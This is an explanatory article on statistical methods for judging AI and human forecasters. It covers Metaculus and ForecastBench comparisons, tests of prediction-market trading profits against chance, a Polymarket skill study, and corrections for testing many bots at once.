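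Metaculus handles the problem by giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so five questions count as about 2.2 and 64 as about six. At a correlation of 0.5, five questions carry only as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so the formula would give them somewhat too much weight. Metaculus concedes that the weights are partly subjective. In a provisional 2024 leaderboard, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th and another, with over 100 forecasts, from 18th to 36th.

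Bootstrapping by event avoids the need to choose a correlation. The evaluator groups the questions by event and draws groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real record. Some events will appear more than once and others not at all, but the questions about each event stay together. The evaluator computes the average score difference for this artificial record and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. Drawing single questions instead would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow.

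The evaluator still has to decide what counts as one event, so it helps to repeat the calculation with broader groups, such as all questions that depend on the oil price. The method also fails with few events. Metaculus tested a weighted bootstrap of questions on a bot with only five weighted questions and got an interval from −4 to 10, while a t-test gave −115 to 130, so it chose the t-test as its standard.

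### Metaculus' bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of bots with ten professional forecasters in a series now called FutureEval. The professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus scores each team's combined forecasts against the other's, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

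| Season | Bots in the team | Head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | No |

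The last score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table was calculated from that p-value by assuming an ordinary t-test, which implies a standard error of about 3.2. The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided, and the comparable two-sided value is about 0.49.

The teams shared 96 questions (after weighting) in Q4 2024, 96 in Q1 2025, 93 in Q2 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. For Q3 2024, Metaculus had planned on about 100.

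In each season through spring 2026, Metaculus chose the bot team using only questions that the professionals did not answer. It explains that choosing bots by their scores on questions that both groups answered would give the bots an unfair advantage, because some would make the team through luck on the same questions used in the comparison. In 2024, Metaculus took the ten best bots on the questions the professionals did not answer, then looked for the team size that scored best on those questions. This produced a team of nine bots in Q3 and a single bot in Q4. Metaculus later found an error in the Q3 calculation and determined that the best team had ten bots, but the correction did not materially change the result. Since 2025, it has taken the top ten.

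The rule changed which bots made the team in the spring. Two bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, finished 6th and 10th in the full tournament but missed the team, while laertes and nostreambot made it. On the shared questions, cassi and jonahSingerbot ranked 4th and 6th among the bots. A team picked from the full leaderboard would have included both, partly because of their answers to the same questions used in the comparison.

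The professionals had some advantages. In spring, they had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes per question. The bot team includes only the best bots. In summer 2026, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Luck also has a large effect on a season's score. In Q4 2024, the single bot gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at year's end, apparently because it used a market value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia. The professionals used the correct figure, $3.6 trillion, and gave a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot gained 124 points, enough to raise its average over 96 questions by more than a point if the question had full weight.

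The precision of the result depends on how much the score differences vary, as well as on the number of questions. The spring 2026 confidence interval is less than half as wide as the Q2 2025 interval, although the numbers of questions were similar. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score differences fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026, probably because the teams disagreed less. Even so, the smallest true gap that the spring contest had an 80% chance of detecting was about 5 points. Being off by 10 percentage points when the true chance is 50%, as in the example above, lowers the score by about 2 points.

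The score rose by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. The standard error of that change is about 4.7 if the seasons were independent, so luck in the questions is an unlikely explanation. The change in the mix of questions accounts for little more than one point of the rise. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, but applying their Q2 2025 average for each question type to the spring mix still gives −18.7. The scores from the first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the true value could have been −15 throughout. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

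The choice of test can change the result. In spring the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. A sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, would give a p-value of about 0.01 in the professionals' favor, assuming no ties. It is the wrong test here because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% has a 90% chance of beating one who correctly says 10%. An evaluator who chose between the tests after seeing the data could report either result, which is why Metaculus committed to a method in advance.

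### ForecastBench and questions that only one side answered

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters who mostly answered different questions. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that Cassi AI's system ranked highest among the AI entries, and that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The one-sided bootstrap p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

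The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024. A paired test is impossible for questions they never saw, so the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two methods. For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, a two-way fixed effects statistical model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. It estimates all the effects together, using forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions, and the benchmark then subtracts the question effect from the score.

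*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes the market half of the benchmark using its published code and data. On the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, which puts it ahead of the superforecasters by 0.0047. If the two samples are independent, Dominus' confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this lead, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.020 to 0.029. That interval contains 0.0173, the size of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

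The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that this advantage is larger when the market price is near 50%, but the effect here was small. Giving the superforecasters the same mix of prices as everyone else would change their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

A larger difficulty is that participants saw each question's market price as of ten days before the forecast was due, and the scoring uses the price on the due date. In the benchmark's own trials, models that saw the price scored a median of 68.1 on its 100-point index, and models that did not scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw a price, scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both appear to have improved on it. Good Judgment's *Not So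 Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly reuse market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Dominus resampled questions instead of events, and the superforecasters' answers all date from a single day, so one surprise in the following months could have affected many of them together. A dataset question can have forecasts for up to eight dates, so one stock's price can count several times. The superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions because the overall score weights the market and dataset halves equally.

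Comparing published scores across dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the adjusted score and converts the sum to a 100-point scale. The score fell because that average had risen by 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. If AI systems answer the same questions in that round, a paired test will be possible.

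### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A reader of Metaculus' Q4 2024 results said they first took "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were almost as good as the professionals. The reader then realized that the same phrase could describe the result of a study with a single question. A small or noisy test rarely finds a significant difference, even when a real one exists.

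People retelling a result can easily lose the distinction between finding no significant difference and showing equal performance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reported the ForecastBench result and explained that "parity" meant statistically indistinguishable. Alexander cited the same announcement for his November statement that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans. That statement may well be true, but a p-value of 0.41 doesn't establish it.

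In an equivalence test, the evaluator sets a margin before seeing the results, equal to the largest difference that would not matter in practice. An ordinary significance test assumes no difference, but this test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, and checks whether the data rule this out. At the 5% level, the evaluator judges the two forecasters equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

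Metaculus did not set a margin, so the margins of 3 and 5 points used here only illustrate the method. For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points, so the teams would pass with a margin of 5 but fail with a margin of 3. For summer 2026, it runs from about −5.5 to 5, so they would fail with either. The summer score is closer to zero and has a much higher p-value, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because the estimate is less precise.

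The choice of margin needs a reason. Five points is what a forecaster would lose by being off by about 15 percentage points on events with a true chance of 50%. A buyer deciding whether to replace professionals with a cheaper system might accept that loss. Someone who wants to show that the bots have caught up should probably use a margin closer to 2 points. A buyer who only needs to know that the system is not much worse can test the lower limit alone, since a better system would be welcome.

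On ForecastBench's market questions, the 90% interval for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is about −0.016 to 0.025, using the same rough standard error as before. An equivalence margin wide enough to contain that interval would exceed the 0.017 by which the superforecasters beat the market. With that margin, the market price could also count as equivalent to the superforecasters if the estimate were precise enough.

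A strict equivalence test also needs many questions. If two teams were exactly equal and their score differences varied as much as in spring 2026, they would need about 700 independent questions to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. At around 100 shared questions a season, the test would take seven seasons, and the bots and models would change several times during that time.

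## Testing trading profits against chance

An evaluator can also test trading profits against chance, using the market price in place of the second forecaster. The test needs a null model, an explicit description of the results to expect without skill. For prediction markets, the simplest null model is that every price is fair, so contracts priced at 30 cents pay off 30% of the time. Under this model, each trade has an expected profit of zero before fees, whatever the trader buys and whenever they sell.

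Suppose a system buys one contract at 95 cents on each of twenty unrelated events and wins all twenty. If the prices are fair, the chance of this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The system has made $1.00 on $19 of purchases, but a single loss would have reduced the profit to zero, because the 95 cents lost would have equaled the profit from the other 19 contracts.

Skill would make this record only a little more likely. If the system had found contracts with a true 98% chance of winning, it would win all twenty 67% of the time, less than twice as often as an unskilled buyer. If prices are fair, the chance of winning every contract drops below 5% only after 59 contracts, and the skilled system would win all 59 only 30% of the time.

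The 36% figure assumes the events are independent. If all twenty contracts depended on the same election, the chance of winning every one could be as high as 95%. The figure also assumes prices are fair, but the favorite-longshot bias on Polymarket shows that they are slightly off. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found a related pattern in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, where traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Someone who always bought No in such markets could beat the fair-price null without any judgment about the events. If 95-cent contracts paid off 97% of the time, the chance of twenty straight wins would be 54%. With enough data, an evaluator can replace each price with the share of past contracts at that price that paid off.

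### Adding up unequal probabilities

Most traders buy at many different prices. The number of wins then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities. An evaluator can build it up one contract at a time. If the new contract costs c, then

chance of k wins = (previous chance of k wins) × (1 − c) + (previous chance of k − 1 wins) × c.

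The table does this for three invented contracts.

| Contracts included | 0 wins | 1 win | 2 wins | 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 70% | 30% | – | – |
| 30 and 60 cents | 28% | 54% | 18% | – |
| 30, 60 and 90 cents | 2.8% | 30.6% | 50.4% | 16.2% |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many wins as the trader had. For two wins out of these three, it is 67%.

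In a larger invented example, a trader buys twenty contracts at 95 cents and twenty at 40 cents, all on unrelated events. If the prices are fair, the expected number of wins is 27, and the chance of 32 or more is about 3%. Using the average price of 67.5 cents for all forty contracts would overstate that chance at about 6%, because it treats the twenty nearly certain outcomes as having only a 67.5% chance each.

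A count of wins doesn't reflect how much the trader staked on each trade. To test profit, the evaluator can keep the trader's actual purchases and repeatedly simulate the contracts' outcomes, using the probabilities implied by their prices. The p-value is the share of simulations in which total profit is at least as large as the trader's actual profit. If several contracts depend on the same event, the simulation has to draw their outcomes together.

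### A limit on any staking plan

These tests need a list of trades. With only an opening and a closing balance, an evaluator can still test the fair-price null, because at fair prices no staking plan has more than a 1/K chance of multiplying the starting money by K.

Fair trades leave the average balance unchanged. Suppose many accounts start with $1 each and stop trading if they reach K dollars. Their average balance is still at most $1. If a share p of the accounts reach K dollars, they contribute at least p × K to that average, and the others contribute at least zero. So p × K is at most 1, which means p is at most 1/K. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for any number of trades and any stakes, as long as balances can't go below zero. It also holds with fees, since they make large gains rarer.

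The buyer of 95-cent contracts can reach the limit exactly. If the buyer reinvests the whole balance each time and wins twenty in a row, the balance is multiplied by 2.79. The chance of this is 36%, or 1/2.79.

The inequality applies to the highest balance the account ever reaches, so an evaluator can check the account every day and stop at any time. If the balance ever reaches 20 times its starting value, the evaluator can reject the fair-price null at the 5% level. An ordinary p-value doesn't allow repeated checking, because recalculating it after every trade gives it many chances to fall below 0.05 by chance.

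But the limit is too loose to be useful for traders who stake little. In the example with 32 wins, the contracts cost $27 and paid $32, a gain of 19%. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a gain this large is at most 84%, while the Poisson-binomial test gives 3%.

### The $35 claim

Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. If prices are fair, an account chosen in advance has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. A trader who staked everything each time could do it with sixteen straight wins at 50 cents, or with 214 straight wins at 95 cents, about one win a day for seven months.

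But Alexander heard about this account because it had done so well, and nobody had named it in advance. To judge whether its profit was luck, a researcher would need Kalshi's own figures on how many accounts could have produced a similar story. For a sense of scale, Polymarket had 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. If that many people each started with $35 and traded at fair prices, up to about 30 of them could be expected to reach $2 million.

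This is an extreme upper limit, because reaching it would require 30 accounts to end with $2 million each, which is all of the roughly $60 million that the 1.72 million accounts would hold at the start. Few people trade in a way that could multiply their money 57,000 times. If one in a hundred did, the expected number of successes would be at most 0.3, and the chance of at least one would be at most about 26%, assuming the accounts' results were independent. Luck combined with selection could therefore be the explanation, but only if a great many people tried something similar.

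The calculation also assumes that the owner added no money. If he had deposited another $20,000, the final balance would be only 100 times the total deposits, and the limit would be 1 in 100. Deposits in other accounts count too. Fifty accounts with $35 each put $1,750 at risk, so a single success would be a 1,143-fold gain on the total. The $35 also has to be the first deposit, not the lowest balance. An account that opened with $1,000, fell to $35 and then rose to $2 million would have grown 2,000-fold.

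Preseen does not appear to have published its own account of the trades. Besides the $2 million figure, Alexander writes that the company claimed to have multiplied its money by 100,000, which would turn $35 into $3.5 million. The test gives nearly the same result with either figure, but the discrepancy is another reason to ask for the account statements.

Forecasting skill could produce a gain this large. Suppose a system buys contracts at 50 cents that have a 60% chance of paying out, and pays Kalshi's fee of 1.75 cents on each. If it stakes the share of its balance that maximizes long-run growth, about 17%, the balance typically grows by 1.4% per bet. Growing the balance 57,000-fold would take about 800 unrelated bets, or nearly four a day for seven months. Finding a 10-percentage-point edge that often would be remarkable, though not absurd in markets with few professional traders. Finding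 enough sellers would be harder, because each bet would be about $170,000 once the balance reached $1 million, and FutureSearch found that some Kalshi contracts have almost no sellers.

If account statements confirmed a single $35 deposit and the trader had no other accounts, luck at fair prices would be a poor explanation for his profit unless tens of thousands of people had tried the same thing. Even then, he may not have estimated probabilities better than the market, since he could have bought below fair value by earning the spread or reacting first to news.

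### Randomizing trade directions on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so researchers can test every account instead of only those whose owners come forward. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung did this in an April 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* It covers 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets (belonging to 98,906 events, according to the Jerusalem Post) and $13.76 billion in trades from 2023 to 2025.

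*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test. For each account, the researchers kept the market, price, size and time of every trade and randomized only whether the account bought or sold. They randomized by event, so that related trades, such as buying "Trump wins" and "Harris loses", stayed linked. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the account's actual profit with the simulated profits. They labeled an account a "skilled winner" if its p-value was below 0.05 and an "unskilled loser" if it was above 0.95.

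| Label | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winner | 3.14% (54,477 accounts) |
| Lucky winner (a profit, but not significant) | 29.0% |
| Unlucky loser (a loss, but not significant) | 61.4% |
| Unskilled loser | 6.4% (110,703 accounts) |
| Market maker | 0.1% |

Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30% of all gains. Lucky winners took nearly all the rest. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram argues that an informed minority, not the crowd as a whole, makes these markets accurate.

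High profits were a poor guide to skill as the study measured it. According to crypto.news, only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. That is not much better than the 68% of all accounts that lost money overall. One would expect this if most of the lucky winners' earlier profits came from luck.

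The skilled label held up better when the researchers classified accounts on one set of events and retested them on others held out at random. Of the accounts that earned the label the first time, 44% earned it again, compared with about 10% for managers of stock mutual funds in published studies. The comparison is only approximate because the tests differ. Fund studies usually test whether success continues into a later period, while a random split puts events from the same months in both sets, so a trader whose edge lasted only through the 2024 election could earn the label in both.

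The count of skilled accounts is harder to interpret. If every account were unskilled and the test worked as intended, 5% would still have a p-value below 0.05. That would be 86,000 of the 1.72 million accounts, more than the 54,477 the study found. But many of the accounts traded on too few events to qualify. Someone who traded on four events has only sixteen possible combinations of directions, so even a perfect record has a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06.

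Nechepurenko says that the main analysis covers only accounts with trades in at least ten events. Yet the 54,477 skilled winners are about 3.14% of all 1.72 million accounts, so that percentage must include accounts below the minimum. Neither Nechepurenko nor the press reports give the number of accounts that met it. If 200,000 accounts were eligible, chance would produce about 10,000 skilled winners, or 18% of those found. With 500,000 it would produce 25,000, or 46%, and with 1.09 million it would account for all of them. But there are more unskilled losers than chance would produce even if all 1.72 million accounts were eligible.

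### Why the test can mistake buyers of favorites for skilled traders

All these expected counts assume that an unskilled account has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. That assumption appears to be badly wrong for accounts that buy favorites.

The earlier buyer of twenty contracts at 95 cents won all twenty, earning 5 cents on each. Reversing a trade means selling the same contract at 95 cents, which would have lost 5 cents. The test therefore treats each event as equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of 5 cents. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations of directions does as well as the real record, so the p-value is about one in a million, and the study would classify the buyer as skilled. Yet at fair prices, 36% of such buyers would win all twenty by chance, about seven times the intended error rate.

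A single loss would erase the profit and raise the p-value to about 0.5, leaving the buyer with 19 gains of 5 cents and one loss of 95 cents. The test cannot account for the risk of a rare large loss until one happens, because it reverses the trades but never changes the outcomes.

The ten-event minimum doesn't solve this. At fair prices, 60% of people who buy ten contracts at 95 cents win all ten, and each gets a p-value of about 0.001. The error shrinks only when accounts have enough events for the occasional losses to appear. Buyers of long shots have the opposite problem. Someone who buys twenty contracts at 5 cents loses all of them 36% of the time at fair prices, and the study would classify that person as an unskilled loser. If many traders prefer long shots, this could explain some of the large number of unskilled losers.

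Buying favorites could also make the label look persistent. A buyer who keeps paying fair prices of 95 cents has a 36% chance of winning twenty in a row on the original events, and the same chance on the held-out events. With ten events in each half, the chance is 60%. A group of such buyers, with no skill, could therefore keep the label about as often as the 44% in the study.

These calculations assume equal stakes, unrelated events and contracts held to settlement, and they rely on Nechepurenko's description of the procedure. The test is not well calibrated in general, although Nechepurenko calls it "statistically well-calibrated". It is well calibrated when contracts cost about 50 cents, because a fair bet at that price is equally likely to win or lose the same amount.

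The size of the error depends on how many of the 54,477 accounts mainly bought favorites. A later study, *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027), suggests that this style is common among profitable traders. It examined 1,101 Polymarket accounts picked partly for recent profits. Of the 587 with enough price data, 40% showed a preference for buying at high prices. The sample is from October 2026 and covers a different population, so it can't give a corrected number of skilled accounts. Gómez-Cram and colleagues could measure the error by keeping the trades fixed and drawing the outcomes at random, with probabilities set by the prices. They have apparently not released their code or the account labels, but anyone able to process Polymarket's full history could run this check.

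The trades of accounts labelled as skilled winners also predicted the next price change and the final outcome, which is better evidence that the traders had information than profit alone. This evidence would be most convincing if it came from events that were not used to label the accounts. Accounts get the label by being on the winning side, so in the events used for labelling, their trades would match the outcomes to some extent even if the traders had no information.

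### Who gets the skilled label

Nechepurenko, who has developed a different method for detecting informed trading, argues that the label could apply to a sports bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeler, a trader exploiting price gaps between exchanges, or an official with secret information. Sports accounted for about 35% of the money traded, politics for 36% and cryptocurrency for 19%. An evaluator of AI forecasters would want separate results for each category, because a fast feed of cryptocurrency prices is of little use for predicting a minister's resignation.

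The test can also miss people with excellent information. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a soldier with making about $410,000 on Polymarket by using classified plans for the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The working paper examines three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal shortly before the operation, and the largest account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. The paper classifies all three as lucky winners because they made too few independent bets.

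The researchers used a separate rule to find such traders. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Their median profit was $2,758. Some may belong to insiders, but newcomers who won one large bet during a popular event would look the same. Nobody has published a check of how many accounts belong to each group.

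### Counting related bets as separate evidence

Jia and Sun used the Poisson-binomial test and studied how badly it fails when bets are related. Suppose a trader buys five contracts at 50 cents that all depend on one election. If the contracts were independent, as the test assumes, the chance of winning all five would be 3%, and five wins would count as significant. But the chance is 50% if the contracts all win or lose together.

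The researchers created artificial markets in which they knew which traders were skilled, and repeated each experiment 2,000 times. When the test ignored the links between events, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the traders it declared skilled had no skill. That share fell to between 0.4% and 0.6% when the test modeled the links and used a stricter threshold designed for related tests.

The lower figures are a best case because the researchers gave the test a correct description of how the events were linked, which an evaluator on a real exchange would have to guess. The experiment also doesn't show how many real traders are skilled. The paper applies the approach to its 1,101 accounts but does not report how many passed.

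To select promising accounts before any statistical test, Jia and Sun propose minimum standards, including at least 20 settled events in 180 days, a win rate of at least 65%, and total gains at least 1.2 times total losses. The last rule helps with the buyer of favorites, because an account without any losses has no such ratio and they treat its status as undetermined rather than qualified. But the win-rate minimum excludes some skilled traders. Someone who buys contracts at 30 cents that pay off 40% of the time would fail it, despite earning an average of 33% on each purchase.

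They also tested whether profits persist from one week to the next. Accounts with a profit in one week had 2.63 times the odds of a profit in the following week. Much of this difference came from accounts that had made neither a profit nor a loss in the previous week, many of them presumably inactive. Using the previous week's result to predict the next lowered the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.231 across all accounts. Without those zero-result accounts, it fell only from 0.248 to 0.246. An evaluator measuring persistence should therefore leave out idle accounts.

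### Profits that depend on a few bets

Jia and Sun found that 69% of the 1.54 million Polymarket accounts active in 2026 had lost money by mid-October, while the top 1% held 89.2% of all profits. This doesn't show that the top 1% are skilled, because a few people betting large amounts at fair prices would produce the same pattern. The example of 30 accounts holding everyone's $60 million illustrates this.

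Profits within one account can be just as concentrated. Jia and Sun built a system that copied purchases by profitable accounts, and ran it for eleven days in October 2026. In a simulation using the actual offers on the exchange, it made 283 purchases for about $693 and gained $44.18. One contract on the price of Ethereum made a profit of $56.07, and the rest lost $11.89 overall.

A version with real money made 20 purchases and lost $3.04. It skipped the Ethereum trade because of a data check. On the 18 trades that both versions made and closed, they lost almost the same amount, $3.23 and $3.19. The simulation's assumptions about prices therefore seem realistic, and the difference in profit came from which trades each version made and how much it staked. The simulated system staked more on 44 early purchases, which gained $75.73, while the other 239 lost $31.55.

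Removing the largest win is a useful check but not a fair test, because someone who buys cheap contracts expects many small losses and a few large gains. Taking away the best result can make even a skilled trader look bad. The simulation based on prices is fairer because it estimates how often unskilled purchases of the same kind would do as well.

A trading record dominated by one large bet is weak evidence of skill. In an invented example, a trader bets $50 on one contract and $1 on each of fifty others. All are priced at 50 cents, and the outcomes are independent. The large bet wins, as do 20 of the small ones, for a profit of $40 on $100 of stakes. If the prices are fair, the chance of doing at least this well is 47%, because it depends almost entirely on the large bet. A t-statistic based on the bell curve would misleadingly put that chance at around 21%, because the profit is about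 0.8 standard deviations above zero.

The evaluator can measure this concentration by dividing the square of the total stakes by the sum of the squared stakes. For the 51 bets, this gives 100²/(50² + 50 × 1²) = 3.9, so the record contains about as much information as four equal bets. The formula assumes the contracts have similar prices and unrelated outcomes. If several contracts depend on one event, the evaluator should first combine their stakes, subtracting opposing bets.

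When an account reinvests its profits, dollar amounts exaggerate how much its success depends on a few events. If $35 grows to about $2.3 million through sixteen doublings, the last bet earns half the final balance, although it took no more skill than the first. Evaluators should instead use the factor by which each event multiplied the balance. Suppose the best event in the Kalshi account multiplied it by 20. The other events would still have multiplied it by about 2,900. At fair prices, the chance of that is at most 1 in 2,900, under the same assumptions about deposits and other accounts. If the best event had multiplied the balance by 5,000, the others would have multiplied it by 11, which luck could produce in up to one in eleven accounts.

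## Correcting for the number of forecasters and versions tried

The tests so far judge one forecaster, chosen before anyone saw the results. But people reading a leaderboard usually ask about the top bot, and some bot will finish first even if all are equally good. Wilson counted 274 bots in Metaculus' summer 2026 contest. Suppose the bots and a fixed reference were all equally good, the bots' luck was independent, and an evaluator tested each bot's lead over the reference. With hundreds of questions, each bot's t-statistic can be treated as a z-score, its equivalent for the normal distribution. At the 5% level (one-sided), about 14 of the 274 would pass by luck. The highest z-score would be about 2.85 on average, and there would be a 99.8% chance of at least one above 2. So even with no differences in skill, we should expect the winner to have a p-value of about 0.002.

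The size of the field also matters when bots compete with people. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals took the top four places in the summer. If all ten professionals and 274 bots were equally skilled and their results were independent, a bot would finish first 96% of the time, and professionals would take the top four places less than one time in a million. Professionals who discuss questions share some of their luck, which makes this result more likely than the calculation suggests. Still, no bot finished first, even though the bots had far more chances to produce a lucky winner.

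Short records add to the problem because their averages vary most. Metaculus noted that in the spring 2026 contest, two bots that forecast only 51 and 137 of the 297 scored questions had averages good enough for the top five. It ranks bots by total score partly for this reason.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 274 bots, a bot passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/274 = 0.00018, which requires a z-score above about 3.56. If no bot has skill, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. This holds however the bots' scores are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false alarm the family-wise error rate. An evaluator should control it when a single false alarm would matter a lot,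 for example before announcing that some bot in the field has beaten the market.

Holm's method gives the same protection and passes at least as many bots. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/274, the next with 0.05/273 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The difference between the Bonferroni and Holm corrections is usually small, but it matters for one of the 65 bots that Metaculus ran in the spring. The bot, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, led the average of these bots by 6.6 points, and its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.0008. This is just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/65 = 0.00077. Ten other bots had smaller p-values and passed, so Holm's limit for this bot is 0.05/55 = 0.00091, and it passes. The calculation assumes independent questions and intervals based on the t-distribution.

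Strong results remain significant under either correction. GreeneiBot2, which won the full contest of 173 bots, beat the field's average by 18.9 points, with a t-statistic of about 10, well above the 3.4 or so that Bonferroni requires. But that field included many weak bots. The runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, was only 0.6 points behind on average, and the two bots' intervals extend about 4 and 5 points either side. GreeneiBot2 was almost certainly better than the average bot, but there is little evidence that it was the best one.

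### Drawing up a shortlist

A buyer who wants ten bots to test further can tolerate a few lucky ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky bots among those declared skilled, at 5%. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at each rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The lowest-ranked bot whose p-value is within its limit passes, along with every bot that has a smaller p-value.

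The table applies the method to ten invented p-values. It also shows the limits for Holm and for Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter version explained below.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
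| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, six bots would pass. Five pass under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the fifth-lowest p-value (0.024) is within its limit of 0.025. These five include the fourth bot, even though its p-value (0.021) is slightly above its own limit. Two pass under Holm and one under Bonferroni.

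The 5% rate applies to the shortlist as a whole, on average over many contests. It doesn't mean that each bot has a 95% chance of being skilled, and the fifth bot's skill is more doubtful than the first's. Estimating how many bots in the whole field are skilled requires a different method, which the next section covers.

Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. Peer scores can violate this condition because they sum to zero on every question, so when a group of similar bots gains, the others must lose. Benjamini-Yekutieli holds under any dependence, but it divides every Benjamini-Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten bots and 6.2 for 274. With this correction, only the first bot in the table passes, and its limit is lower than Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg is probably good enough for a cheap follow-up test,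 but Benjamini-Yekutieli is safer if each shortlisted bot would receive real money to trade.

### Testing the best of a correlated field

Unlike these methods, White's Reality Check (2000) uses information on how the bots' results move together. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes it as a bootstrap that accounts for every strategy examined when it tests the best one. For forecasters, it works as follows.

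1. Compute each bot's average lead over the benchmark, such as the market's Brier score minus the bot's.
2. Resample events as in the bootstrap described earlier, using the same draw for every bot. This preserves the correlations between them.
3. Subtract each bot's real lead from its lead in the draw. The results now represent a field in which no bot is better than the benchmark.
4. Record the largest lead, and repeat the procedure several thousand times.

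The p-value is the share of draws in which the largest lead is at least as large as the real winner's.

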